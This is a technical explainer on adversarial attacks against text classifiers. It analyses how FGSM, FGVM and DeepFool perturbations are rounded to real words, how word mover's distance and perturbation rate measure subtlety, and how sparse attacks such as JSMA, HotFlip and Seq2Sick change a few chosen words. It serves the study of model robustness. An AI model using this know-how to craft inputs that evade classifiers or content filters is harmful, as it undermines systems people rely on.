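The low correlations for five-dimensional word embeddings support the explanation that the agreement comes from having many dimensions. The GloVe row is the most relevant to Gong and colleagues, who used 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings. The highest correlation in that row is for a collection of Reuters news reports, the same kind of text as in two of their three datasets.

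These correlations can't be applied directly to attacks because they describe pairs of separate documents. An adversarial text is a copy with a few words replaced, and the attack doesn't pick the replacements at random. Still, the nine texts from Gong and colleagues are consistent with the correlations.

Kusner and colleagues had reported a much larger benefit from using travel distances. They classified documents by their nearest neighbours, and WMD led to 42% as many errors as a bag-of-words distance, averaged over eight datasets. Sato and colleagues point out that this comparison used raw word counts for the bag of words, so two documents on the same topic could seem far apart because one was longer. When they used word frequencies for both methods, WMD led to 92% as many errors as the bag of words. The travel distances carry some useful information, but most of the original advantage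 came from normalising the word counts for WMD and not for the bag of words.

An attack that changes few words will usually have a low WMD as well as a low perturbation rate, so the two figures are not independent evidence that the attack is subtle. Researchers who want a more informative second figure could report the mean embedding distance between the original words and their replacements. This is easy to calculate because they know which word replaced which, and it does not depend on how many words changed.

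### When the two measures disagree

WMD and the perturbation rate can still rank two attacks differently. Consider two ways of altering the same ten-word text:

| Change | Perturbation rate | WMD |
|---|---|---|
| One replacement at distance 8 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Two replacements at distance 2 each | 20% | 0.4 |

The figure of 0.4 is correct only if no other pairing of the words gives a smaller distance. The single replacement changes fewer words but has twice the WMD. If both changes fool the classifier equally reliably, which attack looks subtler depends on the measure used.

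An attack that changes fewer words has the higher WMD when it moves those words far enough to make up for their smaller number. In the example, the first attack changes half as many words but moves its word four times as far. The same happens in the out-of-order pair among the nine real texts, where FGVM's Reuters-2 text has a lower perturbation rate than FGSM's film review (7.5% against 9.3%) but a higher WMD (0.59 against 0.40), because its words moved about 1.8 times as far.

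Disagreements are less likely when all embeddings have the same length, because the distances between words then vary less. The distance from "Obama" to "band" is 1.342, while two moves as short as "cat" to "dog" total 1.382. Even an unrelated replacement can therefore add less to word mover's distance than two close ones.

In an example from Sato and colleagues, changing the first word of "Obama greets" to give "band greets" produces a WMD of 0.67, while changing both words to give "President speaks" produces 1.08. The second version is closer in meaning to the original, but it is the larger change by both WMD and the number of words replaced.

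### Word order

WMD uses only the words in each document and how often they occur, so word order doesn't affect it. The distance between "The President greets the press in Chicago" and "The press greets the President in Chicago" is zero, although who greets whom is reversed. In *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix*, Yamagiwa, Yokoi and Shimodaira note that WMD therefore has difficulty distinguishing sentences that share many similar words but differ greatly in meaning. They propose a version that also accounts for sentence structure, using information from the language model BERT about how the words in a sentence relate to one another.

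WMD can also miss word replacements. Suppose an attack changes "good, not bad" in a review to "bad, not good". This reverses the opinion, but WMD is zero because both versions contain the same words. The perturbation rate does count the two changed positions. An attack that rounds noisy embeddings is unlikely to produce such a swap, but the example shows that WMD can be zero even when each new word is far from the one it replaced in embedding space.

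WMD also doesn't depend on where in the text a replacement occurs, so an odd replacement in a headline adds as much to the distance as the same replacement in the last paragraph.

### Choices that change the value

Two WMD values are comparable only if the researchers who computed them handled the embeddings and the text in the same way.

**Embedding length.** Embeddings can differ in length as well as direction, and many programs rescale them all to length 1 before computing WMD. In the Gensim tutorial, rescaling reduces the WMD between the Obama and President sentences from 3.37 to 1.02. This drop shows that the downloaded embeddings weren't already normalised, although the tutorial describes them that way. Sato and colleagues found that all the embeddings in the data released by Kusner and colleagues had length 1, and they could reproduce the published accuracy only with these rescaled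 embeddings.

If embeddings are rescaled to length 1, any two are at most 2 apart, so a text with *n* replacements cannot have a WMD above 2*n*/*L*. For DeepFool's film review, which has one changed word in 200, that limit is 0.01, but Gong and colleagues report 0.0317. Their reported WMD exceeds this limit for all nine of their texts, so they almost certainly did not rescale the embeddings. They also report that the numbers in their GloVe embeddings range from about −5.16 to 5.04, whereas those in an embedding of length 1 must lie between −1 and 1.

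In another Gensim forum discussion, *Word Mover's Distance in Gensim (semi-normalized results?)*, Mohr (2023) explains that the library's WMD function now rescales embeddings by default, although users can turn this off. Anyone who repeats the 2018 experiment with the default setting will get much lower values for the same texts.

Kusner and colleagues remove stop words because these words reveal little about a document's topic. Removing them from "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" leaves four of the seven words and raises the weight of each from 1/7 to 1/4. Replacing one of the four with a word at distance 0.8 then adds 0.20 to WMD, compared with 0.11 if the stop words stay in.

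Changes to stop words don't affect WMD, so an attack can replace one stop word with another and leave WMD at zero, however ungrammatical the result. Common lists of stop words include "not", so deleting "not" from a review can reverse the review's meaning and still leave WMD at zero. This may not matter much when sorting documents by topic, but it is a serious weakness when checking whether an altered text still means the same thing.

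Kusner and colleagues drop any word that has no embedding. They suggest this may explain why word mover's distance performed worse on a set of medical abstracts, which contain many technical terms.

WMD drops words that have no embedding, which makes it a poor measure of misspellings. Suppose an attack misspells one word in a ten-word text with no repeated words, and the misspelling has no embedding. The altered text then has nine known words, each with a weight of 1/9. The original word's weight of 0.1 is split equally among those nine words, so WMD equals 0.1 times its average distance from them. This figure depends on the rest of the text but not on the misspelling, so a barely visible typing error and a string of random letters give the same result. Nearest-neighbour reconstruction avoids this problem because every replacement comes from the embedding vocabulary.

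Word mover's distance (WMD) depends on the choice of embedding, because different embeddings put the same words at different distances. Kusner and colleagues tested several embeddings on the same classification tasks. When they used WMD to classify recipes by region of origin, the error rate was 45.1% with an embedding trained on news articles and 52.7% with one trained on papers from a machine-learning conference. The conference-paper embedding was also trained on far less text and used fewer numbers to represent each word, so the mismatch in subject is not the only possible cause of the higher error rate.

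Gong and colleagues appear to have used the same embedding to choose replacements and to measure them. This creates another problem when the embedding wrongly places two words close together, as some embeddings do with "good" and "bad". The attack is then more likely to swap one for the other, and the swap adds little to the WMD.

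## What does raising the noise or overshoot parameter do?

FGSM and FGVM have a noise scale, ε, and DeepFool has an overshoot parameter. Raising either setting makes the noise in an image gradually more visible, but in a text it may change nothing at first and then replace several words at once. This happens because nearest-neighbour reconstruction restores each original word unless its embedding has moved far enough towards another word.

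### The rounding condition

Let *e* be the embedding of the original word, *v* the embedding of another word, and δ the noise that the attack adds to *e*. Rounding can replace the original word with the other one only if *e* + δ is closer to *v* than to *e*.

This depends on two lengths. *D* is the distance from *e* to *v*. The projection *p* is how far the noise carries the embedding in the direction of *v*. The squared distances from the perturbed embedding are then

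- to the original word: ‖δ‖²
- to the other word: ‖δ‖² − 2*Dp* + *D*²

The other word is closer if *D*² is less than 2*Dp*, which gives the rounding condition:

*p* > *D*/2

The noise has to move the embedding more than halfway to the other word, measured along the line between the two. Noise at right angles to that line adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it doesn't help, however strong it is.

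The projection can't be longer than the noise itself, so noise of length 3 can never replace a word with one that is 6 or more units away.

Even long noise often leaves a word unchanged, because the word changes only if the vocabulary happens to contain another word roughly in the direction of the noise. In 300 dimensions, noise of length 5 typically moves an embedding only about 0.3 units along a direction unrelated to the noise (5 divided by the square root of 300).

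One remedy is to aim the noise at real words, as *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* does. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) goes further and restricts the noise to combinations of the directions towards a word's *K* nearest neighbours. This rules out the many directions that have no close substitute.

Stronger noise can also lead to a worse replacement. Suppose a word has two neighbours, A and B, and the attacker doubles the noise:

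| Neighbour | Distance *D* | Projection needed | Projection, weak noise | Projection, doubled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 3.5 |

With the weak noise, only A meets the condition, so A replaces the original word. With the doubled noise, both meet it, and rounding picks B because it is closer to the perturbed embedding. B's squared distance from that embedding is 10 less than the original word's, while A's is 8 less. The number of changed words stays the same, but the distance between the original word and its replacement rises from 2 to 5. Raising the noise can therefore increase word mover's distance both by changing more words and by moving each of them further.

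### Accuracy before and after rounding

In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, Gong and colleagues measured accuracy under attack both on the perturbed embeddings and on the finished texts. For FGSM on the IMDB film reviews, where the classifier's accuracy without an attack was 87.87%, they found:

| Noise scale ε | Accuracy before rounding | Accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.13% | 67.70% |
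| 0.40 | 12.13% | 13.34% |

Before the embeddings were rounded back to words, the attack was equally strong at both noise scales. After rounding, the extra noise lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points because it helped the attack survive the conversion.

The attack probably changed the label of every review, even though accuracy afterwards was 12.13% rather than zero. The classifier mislabelled exactly 12.13% of reviews before the attack (100% minus 87.87%). IMDB has only two classes, so flipping every label would correct those reviews and make all the others wrong, leaving an accuracy of 12.13%.

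This would happen if the attack pushed each review away from the label the classifier had predicted rather than away from the true label. Gong's public code for attacking images, *Craft Image Adversarial Samples with Tensorflow*, posted under the username gongzhitaao, appears to work this way, since its FGSM function takes the classifier and the input but no true label. If the text experiments did the same, an accuracy of 12.13% would mean the attack succeeded completely, and rounding barely weakened it at ε = 0.40.

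Even without rounding, an attack may not succeed on every input. On some image datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not get FGSM to fool the classifier on every image, even with a very large ε.

Based on the accuracy figures, the attack success rate was between 23% and 37% at ε = 0.25 and between 85% and 99% at ε = 0.40. The exact rates depend on how many of the reviews classified correctly after the attack had been misclassified before it.

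DeepFool shows the same pattern on Reuters-5, the five-class news dataset. Accuracy on the finished texts fell from 87.01% without an attack to 40.34% with an overshoot of 20 and 14.02% with an overshoot of 50. The corresponding success rates are between 54% and 69% at an overshoot of 20 and between 84% and 99% at 50. These results don't show which of the two attacks is better, because the datasets differ and the settings are on different scales.

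### How much noise each word receives

With 300-dimensional embeddings, FGSM usually moves each word by about 17.3ε, which is 4.3 units at ε = 0.25 and 6.9 units at ε = 0.40.

A noise scale of 0.25 to 0.40 is about as large as the difference between one word and another. In the nine altered texts that Gong and colleagues printed, the average distance per changed word ranged from 3.3 to 8.2. Spread evenly over the 300 numbers in a word vector, that is a difference of 0.19 to 0.47 in each number. For images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the default ε in the gongzhitaao code is only 0.01.

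Even so, FGSM changed only 9% to 20% of the words in its three printed texts. One reason may be that the noise often pointed away from any suitable word. Another may be that many words received no noise.

Many convolutional text classifiers use max pooling. Each filter computes a response to every group of neighbouring words in the text, and max pooling keeps only the highest response. If a word is in none of the groups that produced the filters' highest responses, a small change to it has no effect on the output, so all 300 of its gradient entries are zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the word unchanged at any noise scale.

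Suppose a classifier has 50 filters that each cover three words. The winning groups contain at most 150 different words, so in a review of 239 words, at least 89 receive no noise. The number is probably higher, because several filters tend to respond to the same striking phrase.

FGVM also adds no noise to a word whose gradient is zero. DeepFool recomputes the gradient after each step, so a word with no gradient at first may receive some noise later. But the overshoot only scales the total perturbation, so it can't change a word that has received no noise by the end.

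### A ten-word example

An invented example shows how the parameter determines which words change. A linear classifier gives a ten-word text a score of 3, where a positive score means the correct label and a negative score the wrong one. The gradient has a length of 3 at the first word, 2 at the second and 0.5 at each of the other eight. Moving a word one unit along its gradient lowers the score by the gradient's length at that word. Each word's only possible replacement lies 2 units away in that direction, so the word changes once it has moved more than 1 unit.

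Consider first noise that is proportional to the gradient, as in FGVM. With a factor *s*, the first word moves 3*s*, the second 2*s* and the others 0.5*s* each. The score falls by *s* times the sum of the squared gradient lengths:

*s* × (9 + 4 + 8 × 0.25) = 15*s*

The perturbed embeddings therefore reach the decision boundary at *s* = 0.2. At that point the first word has moved 0.6 units and the others less, so rounding restores every original word. The first word changes when *s* exceeds 1/3, the second when it exceeds 1/2, and the other eight when it exceeds 2.

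Suppose every word now gets noise of the same length, as in FGSM, but pointing along that word's gradient to keep the example simple. The score falls by 9 for each unit of length, so the embeddings reach the boundary at a length of 1/3. No word changes until the length exceeds 1, and then all ten change together.

| Noise | Setting | Words changed | Score after rounding | WMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
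| Proportional to gradient | *s* up to 1/3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Proportional to gradient | *s* from 1/3 to 1/2 | 1 | −3 | 0.2 |
| Proportional to gradient | *s* from 1/2 to 2 | 2 | −7 | 0.4 |
| Proportional to gradient | *s* above 2 | 10 | −15 | 2.0 |
| Equal for all words | length up to 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Equal for all words | length above 1 | 10 | −15 | 2.0 |

The WMD values assume that no other pairing of old and new words gives a shorter total distance.

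Replacing the first word alone flips the label. It lowers the score by 6, twice what the attack needs, because rounding moves the word the full 2 units to its replacement. Rounding erases weak noise but amplifies any noise that moves a word more than halfway to its replacement.

With proportional noise, raising *s* from 0.4 to 0.6 doubles both the perturbation rate and WMD without making the attack on this text more successful. Across a dataset, the higher setting may still make more attacks succeed, since other texts need stronger noise before any of their words change. An attacker who uses one setting for all texts therefore alters the easy ones more than necessary to fool the difficult ones.

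With equal noise, the attacker has no such choice in this example, because either no words change or all ten do. Actual FGSM attacks are less abrupt. Some words change at a lower noise scale than others because real words have neighbours at different distances and in different directions.

### The noise scale as an exchange rate

For FGVM, a little algebra shows exactly what ε trades against what. Let *g* be the gradient at one word, so that the noise is ε*g*. Rounding picks the vocabulary word *v* with the smallest squared distance to *e* + ε*g*. This is the same word that maximises

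*g* · (*v* − *e*) − *D*²/(2ε)

The first term estimates how much the loss would rise if *v* replaced the original word, treating the loss as linear. The second term is a penalty for *v*'s distance from the original word, and doubling ε halves this penalty. The original word scores zero on both terms, so it stays unless some replacement's estimated rise in the loss exceeds its penalty.

In the ten-word example, each replacement is at distance 2, so the penalty is 2/*s*. Replacing the first word lowers the score by 6, the second by 4 and each of the others by 1. The penalty drops below 6 when *s* rises above 1/3, below 4 when *s* rises above 1/2 and below 1 when *s* rises above 2. These values of *s* are the thresholds in the table.

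FGVM is efficient in the narrow sense that, if the nearest-neighbour search is exact, no other set of replacements with the same total squared distance would have a larger estimated effect on the loss. This supports Gong's assumption that adding more noise to important features leads to good replacements.

But the estimate comes from the gradient, which is reliable only for small moves, and moving from one word to another is a large one. The true effect on a neural network may be much weaker than estimated, or even have the opposite sign.

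The penalty also differs from both measures of visible change, perturbation rate and WMD. Because it depends on squared distance, one move of 4 units adds the same penalty as four moves of 2 units. FGVM may therefore change several words slightly when a single distant replacement would have the same effect. The single replacement is better for an attacker who wants a low perturbation rate. It also gives a lower WMD in this example, since the four smaller moves add up to 8 units.

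For FGSM, the same calculation uses the sign of the gradient instead of the gradient itself. The first term then no longer estimates the rise in the loss, because it gives equal weight to small and large components of the gradient. Raising ε still reduces the penalty on distant replacements, but the attack doesn't use the extra distance on the words that would do most to fool the classifier.

### Why text needs an overshoot of 20 to 50

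For images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed to multiply DeepFool's perturbation by only 1.02. Gong and colleagues report the whole multiplier as the overshoot, so their settings of 20 to 50 should be compared with 1.02, not 0.02.

An attack on a text must cross the boundary and also move the words more than halfway to their replacements. In the ten-word example, DeepFool reaches the boundary at *s* = 0.2. A multiplier of 1.02 raises *s* to 0.204, and rounding restores every original word. The first word changes only when the multiplier exceeds 1.67, the second when it exceeds 2.5, and the other eight when it exceeds 10.

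Longer documents can need much larger multipliers, because DeepFool's shortest route to the boundary may spread the movement over many words. Suppose a news report has 130 words that all matter equally, and the boundary is 3 units away. Each word then moves only 3/√130, or about 0.26 units. If the replacements are 6 units away, a word must move more than 3 units to change, so the multiplier must exceed 11.4 even if the noise points straight at the replacement. If only half of the movement is in that direction, the multiplier must exceed 22.8. These numbers are invented, but they show that even an ordinary classifier can require a multiplier of 20 or more.

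Gong's way of calculating the perturbation may also have raised the overshoot. The correct first step to a linear boundary has length |*f*|/‖*w*‖, where *f* is the score and ‖*w*‖ is the length of its gradient. In the notes to the gongzhitaao code, Gong explains that this version leaves out the last division by ‖*w*‖, so the step has length |*f*|. The gradients seemed so small that dividing by their length again would make the noise "explode".

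If the gradient has a length of 0.05, the correct step is 20 times as long as the one in this code. An overshoot of 20 would then take the text only to the boundary, not 20 times as far. The code also runs DeepFool for only three rounds by default, whereas the original method continues until the label changes, so short steps might never reach the boundary.

This code is for images, and Gong and colleagues may have used a different formula for text. If they used the same one, the texts went less far past the boundary than their overshoot values suggest. In either case, a researcher who copies a setting of 20 into a standard DeepFool implementation could add far more noise, and change far more words, than Gong and colleagues did.

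### The missing trade-off curve

For each noise level, Gong and colleagues report accuracy but not the average perturbation rate or the average WMD. They give those two measures only for the nine texts they print. Their results therefore show that a higher setting makes the attack stronger, but not how much more visible the changes become, so readers cannot use them to draw the trade-off curve.

*TextBugger* reports both the success rate and the share of words changed for its FGSM and DeepFool baselines, but it gives only one result per attack for each classifier and dataset. Against a convolutional classifier on IMDB, neither attack did better on both measures. FGSM succeeded on 36.2% of texts and changed 10.6% of the words, while DeepFool succeeded on 23.9% and changed 2.7%.

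The FGSM success rate of 36.2% in *TextBugger* suggests that the attack used a weak setting. Gong and colleagues used a similar classifier, the same dataset and the same kind of 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings, and their success rate was between 23% and 37% at ε = 0.25 but at least 85% at ε = 0.40. *TextBugger* doesn't report a noise scale or an overshoot alongside its results, so it's hard to tell whether the method or the setting made the attacks weak. A stronger setting would probably have fooled the classifier more often, but it would also have changed more than 10.6% of the words.

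The results cover three classifiers on two datasets, which gives six points for each attack. Joining these points would not give a trade-off curve, because a curve has to keep the classifier and dataset fixed while the noise or overshoot parameter changes, and these points differ in one or both.

*Iterative Adversarial Attack on Image-guided Story Ending Generation* (2023) comes closer to such a test, though with a different attack and task. The systems under attack write a story's ending with the help of an image. In a test on 100 stories, raising the number of perturbed words from one to five increased the success rate, but the attack took longer and the altered text became less fluent and less similar to the original. The attacker sets the number of words directly here, whereas with ε or the overshoot, the attacker learns that number only after rounding.

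*SemAttack* (2022) also adds noise in the embedding space but rounds the result differently. It adjusts the noise over many steps and converts the result back into tokens (words or parts of words) after each step. Each token can be replaced only by one of a limited set of candidates with related meanings, and most tokens stay the same. This limit matters most when the noise is strong. In the earlier example with neighbours A and B, the attack would still choose A after the noise doubled if B were not a candidate.

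A researcher could draw the missing curve by running FGSM, FGVM and DeepFool on the same texts at many settings and recording the success rate, perturbation rate and WMD at each. It would also be worth choosing the setting separately for each text, raising it in small steps until the finished text fools the classifier. In the ten-word example, this search would stop after changing one word with proportional noise, but would still change all ten with equal noise.

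A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible settings, would need fewer tries, but it assumes that any setting above a successful one also succeeds. That assumption can fail for text, because stronger noise may swap an effective replacement for a more distant and less effective one. Raising the setting in small steps is safer. With FGSM and FGVM, the attacker can reuse the gradient but has to repeat the nearest-neighbour search and run the classifier again at every step.

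## Why can changing a few chosen words beat perturbing many?

An attacker who sets a noise scale or an overshoot learns which words have changed only after rounding. The attacker can instead choose a few words first and leave the rest unchanged. This often gives a better trade-off because a classifier's decision usually depends much more on some words than on others, while the perturbation rate and word mover's distance (WMD) increase with every changed word, even one that barely affects the decision.

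### Sparse by design or sparse after rounding

The three DeepFool texts that Gong and colleagues printed change only one or two words each, but DeepFool usually moves many words a little before rounding restores most of them.

An attack that is sparse by design changes one or a few positions at a time, runs the classifier on the resulting text and stops when the label flips, leaving every other word unchanged. *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* points out that most text attacks of the time already worked roughly this way, by finding the characters, words or sentences that most influenced the prediction and editing those.

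### The best use of a fixed distance

A short derivation shows why concentrating the change should help. Let δᵢ be the displacement of word *i*, from its own embedding to that of its replacement, with δᵢ = 0 for an unchanged word. The upper limit on WMD for replaced words then becomes

WMD ≤ (‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δ_L‖) / *L*

Let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of the loss at word *i*. To first order, meaning that the loss is treated as linear, the attack raises the loss by

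*g*₁ · δ₁ + *g*₂ · δ₂ + … + *g*_L · δ_L

Each term is at most ‖*g*ᵢ‖ · ‖δᵢ‖, and it reaches that value when the word moves straight along its gradient. If *G* is the length of the largest word gradient, then

estimated rise in loss ≤ *G* · (‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δ_L‖)

The attacker reaches this limit by applying the whole distance to the word with the largest gradient. The same distance applied to a word whose gradient is half as large increases the loss only half as much.

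The best way to spend a budget is different when the budget is a different norm:

| What the attacker limits | Best use of the limit, to first order | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any one number (ℓ∞) | Change every number by the full amount | FGSM |
| Straight-line length of the whole change (ℓ2) | Move each word in proportion to its gradient | FGVM |
| Sum of the distances that words move | Move only the word with the largest gradient | Replacing one word |

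An ℓ∞ limit caps how far each word can move, regardless of how far the others move, so FGSM perturbs even unimportant words. Word Mover's Distance (WMD) adds up the movement of all the words, so under a WMD limit, moving an unimportant word leaves less room to move the important ones. FGSM is therefore the best attack under ℓ∞, a measure of visibility that suits pixels, but it does badly under WMD.

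Concentrating the perturbation on one word helps more when the gradient is more uneven across words. Moving only the most important word raises the estimated loss more than moving every word the same distance along its gradient, by a factor of *G* divided by the average gradient length. That factor is 3.3 in the ten-word example.

This argument is about estimates, and one of its limits is that it bounds the sum of the displacements, which can be larger than WMD when several words change.

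A real vocabulary also rarely contains a replacement that lies straight along the gradient. The gain per unit of distance is the gradient's length multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of the replacement. If one word has a gradient of length 3 but its best replacement has a cosine of 0.2, changing it gains 0.6 per unit. A word with a gradient of length 2 and a replacement with a cosine of 0.5 gains 1.0 per unit, so it is the better word to change.

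As with FGVM, the gradient is unreliable for changes as large as replacing a whole word. Words also interact. Changing "not" in "not good" alters how "good" affects the prediction, so gradients computed before the first replacement may be wrong for the second.

If the attacker has to limit the perturbation rate instead of WMD, the best replacement is the one that raises the loss most, however far it is from the original word. Suppose replacement A raises the loss by 4 at distance 8, and replacement B raises it by 2 at distance 2. B is better under a limit on WMD because it raises the loss twice as much per unit of distance, while A is better under a limit on the number of words changed. Under either limit, the attacker does better by changing words that strongly affect the loss.

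### Building the sum into the attack

*SparseFool* (2018) applies the same reasoning to images. It looks for the change with the smallest ℓ1 norm that alters the label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. To make this tractable, it treats the decision boundary as flat near the image, which is reasonable because the boundaries of image networks curve little there. With a flat boundary, the smallest change moves the most influential pixel to the end of its range, then the next most influential, until the label changes. Text attacks are similarly constrained because each position can contribute no more than its best replacement does.

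Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, put the sum of displacements directly into a text attack. Their targets were systems that turn one text into another, such as translators and summarisers. The attack minimises

*L*(*X* + δ) + λ · (‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δ_N‖)

where *X* is the table of embeddings, *N* is the number of words, and *L* is low when the system produces the output the attacker wants. Statisticians call the second term a group lasso, because it treats all the numbers in one word's embedding as a group. The factor λ sets the price of distance, and a smaller λ makes the attack likelier to succeed but the changes larger.

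The more common penalty, the squared ℓ2 norm, left almost every word displaced. Squaring makes the penalty on very small moves negligible, so even an unimportant word is worth moving slightly. The group lasso penalty instead grows in proportion to the size of each word's move. Near the original text, moving a word is therefore worthwhile only if its gradient norm exceeds λ, and most words' gradients are smaller than that.

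Cheng and colleagues also tried the method of Gong and colleagues, which rounds to real words only once, at the end. They used it to try to make a summariser include chosen keywords, and it failed on all 100 texts. They attribute this to the high-dimensional embedding space, where the nearest real word can be far from the perturbed embedding. Their own attack therefore rounds at every step and adds a penalty that keeps the embeddings close to real words between roundings. They report high success rates with fewer than three changed words. However, forcing particular words into a summary is much harder than flipping a label, so the 100 failures are weak evidence of how rounding once at the end performs against ordinary classifiers.

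### JSMA and the saliency score

The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) was an early sparse attack on images. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, start from the network's Jacobian, a table that gives the rate at which each class's output changes with each input number. For a target class *t*, the attack works out two rates for each input *i*:

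- *a*ᵢ, the rate at which the output for class *t* rises as input *i* increases
- *b*ᵢ, the rate at which the outputs of all the other classes, added together, rise

The saliency score is *a*ᵢ · |*b*ᵢ|, but it is zero if *a*ᵢ is negative or *b*ᵢ is positive. A high score means that increasing this input helps the target class and hurts its rivals. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
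2. Calculate the saliency scores.
3. Change the highest-scoring input by a fixed amount.
4. Stop if the network outputs the target class or the number of changed inputs reaches a limit.

In practice, few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA scores pairs. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has rates of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the rival classes, and another has rates of −0.5 and −6. The first pixel fails because it slightly raises the rival classes' output, and the second fails because it lowers the target's. Their rates add up to 4.5 and −5.9, and multiplying the sizes of these two sums gives the pair a score of 26.55.

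These rates have to come from the network's raw class scores. With probabilities, which always add up to 1, any gain for the target would equal the combined drop for the other classes, so the second factor would add no information.

The attack could make the classifier label images of handwritten digits as any chosen wrong digit 97.10% of the time, changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of the 784 in each image. The changes to those pixels were large, and one version of the attack raised each chosen pixel by the full range from 0 to 1.

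Gong and colleagues tried JSMA on text but reported only that its mechanism made it "not directly applicable" to their method. A likely reason is that JSMA changes one or two numbers, while a word's embedding has 300. Suppose the nearest useful replacement is 6 units away and the difference is spread evenly over all 300 numbers. The embedding must move more than 3 units towards the replacement to be closer to it than to the original word, but changing one number by 1 moves the embedding only 0.058 units in that direction. The number would have to change by about 52, and the values in their GloVe embeddings span only about 10. Rounding to the nearest word would therefore restore the original in almost every case.

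The Jacobian is still useful if the attacker applies it to whole words. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues did this in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), two years before the work by Gong and colleagues. They attacked a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The attack selects a word and finds the signs of the changes that would lower the score of the current label. It then searches a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose difference from the original best matches those signs, and repeats the process until the label changes.

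This attack fooled the network on all of the roughly 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 of 71.06 words, or about 13%. It could be improved, because the published algorithm has no rule for choosing which word to replace and, like FGSM, ignores the size of the gradient. It also doesn't limit how odd the replacement can be. For example, it changed "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night".

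### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient to choose the position and the replacement together. Their attack represents each character or word as a list of zeros with a single 1. Replacing symbol *a* with symbol *b* moves the 1, so the estimated rise in the loss is

∂*J*/∂*x*_b − ∂*J*/∂*x*_a

where *x*_a and *x*_b are the entries for the two symbols at that position. One run of the classifier and one gradient computation give this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. A search without gradients would have to test each altered text separately. For a 239-word review and a dictionary of 10,000 words, that is about 2.4 million texts for a single replacement.

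If the classifier uses embeddings, the estimate for a word equals *g* · (*v* − *e*), where *e* is the embedding of the original word and *v* is that of the replacement. This is also the first term of what FGVM maximises when its noise is rounded to real words. HotFlip lacks FGVM's penalty on distance and limits the number of replacements instead. Without further rules, it therefore chooses a distant word over a close one whenever the distant word's estimated gain is larger.

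HotFlip can choose several changes greedily, making the best change, recomputing the gradient on the altered text and repeating. It can also use beam search, which keeps the *b* most promising partly altered texts at each step. The score of a series of changes is the sum of their estimated gains, each computed on the text just before that change. Recomputing the gradient accounts for some of the interaction between changes, and the beam keeps a first change that looks second-best but combines well with later ones. For *r* changes, beam search needs a number of classifier runs proportional to *b* · *r*, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

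Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this mainly on a classifier that reads news articles character by character. Changing "mood" to "mooP" flipped one article's label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. Using beam search with a beam width of 10 and changing at most 10% of characters, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles. Greedy search succeeded less often, especially when high confidence was required. When the confidence threshold was 50%, beam search needed to change only 4.18% of characters on average.

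### DeepFool without the rounding

DeepFool's estimate of the decision boundary can also guide a sparse attack. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, divide the classifier into an encoder, which turns the whole text into one vector, and a final part that classifies the vector. Each round of the attack has these steps:

1. Replace each candidate word in turn with an unknown-word symbol, and measure how much the probability of the true label falls. Select the word with the largest fall.
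2. Use DeepFool to find the point on the decision boundary closest to the text's vector.
3. Look up the selected word's synonyms in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and run the encoder on the text with each synonym in place.
4. Keep the synonym that moves the vector furthest towards that boundary point. If every synonym moves it away, leave the word as it is.

In step 1, the attack selects which position to change by measuring the effect of removing the word altogether, so this step doesn't rely on a small-step estimate. The attack then uses the boundary estimate to select a synonym. It stops when the label changes or the candidate words run out.

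Each vector in step 3 comes from a real text, so no noise is lost to rounding. In one film review, replacing "tedious" with "wordy" moved the vector from 2.45 units on the correct side of the boundary to 1.89 units on the wrong side. In another, changing "great" to "smashing" reduced the distance to the boundary from 1.56 to 0.01, and then changing "definitely" to "unquestionably" moved the vector across it.

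| Dataset | Classifier | Attack success rate | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Convolutional | 96.12% | 3.19% |
| IMDB film reviews | Recurrent | 99.09% | 2.97% |
| AG's News | Convolutional | 86.49% | 16.33% |
| AG's News | Recurrent | 87.08% | 14.91% |

In three of the four cases the attack dominated PWWS, an earlier synonym attack.

The share of words replaced is about five times as high in the news articles as in the IMDB reviews, but the number replaced is similar. The reviews average 258 words and the articles 43, so about eight words are replaced in a typical review and seven in a typical article. A low perturbation rate on IMDB partly reflects the length of the reviews. Meng and Wattenhofer suggest that longer texts are easier to attack and that a four-class classifier is harder to fool than a two-class one.

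### How close greedy choice comes to the best

Choosing the best few words to replace is hard in general. In a 100-word text with 15 possible replacements for each word, there are about 57 trillion ways to replace exactly five words. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

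Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a target. Each word has one of the numbers as its value, every replacement has the value zero, and the attacker tries to bring the total as close as possible to the target. An attack method that always found the best set of words to replace would then also solve subset sum.

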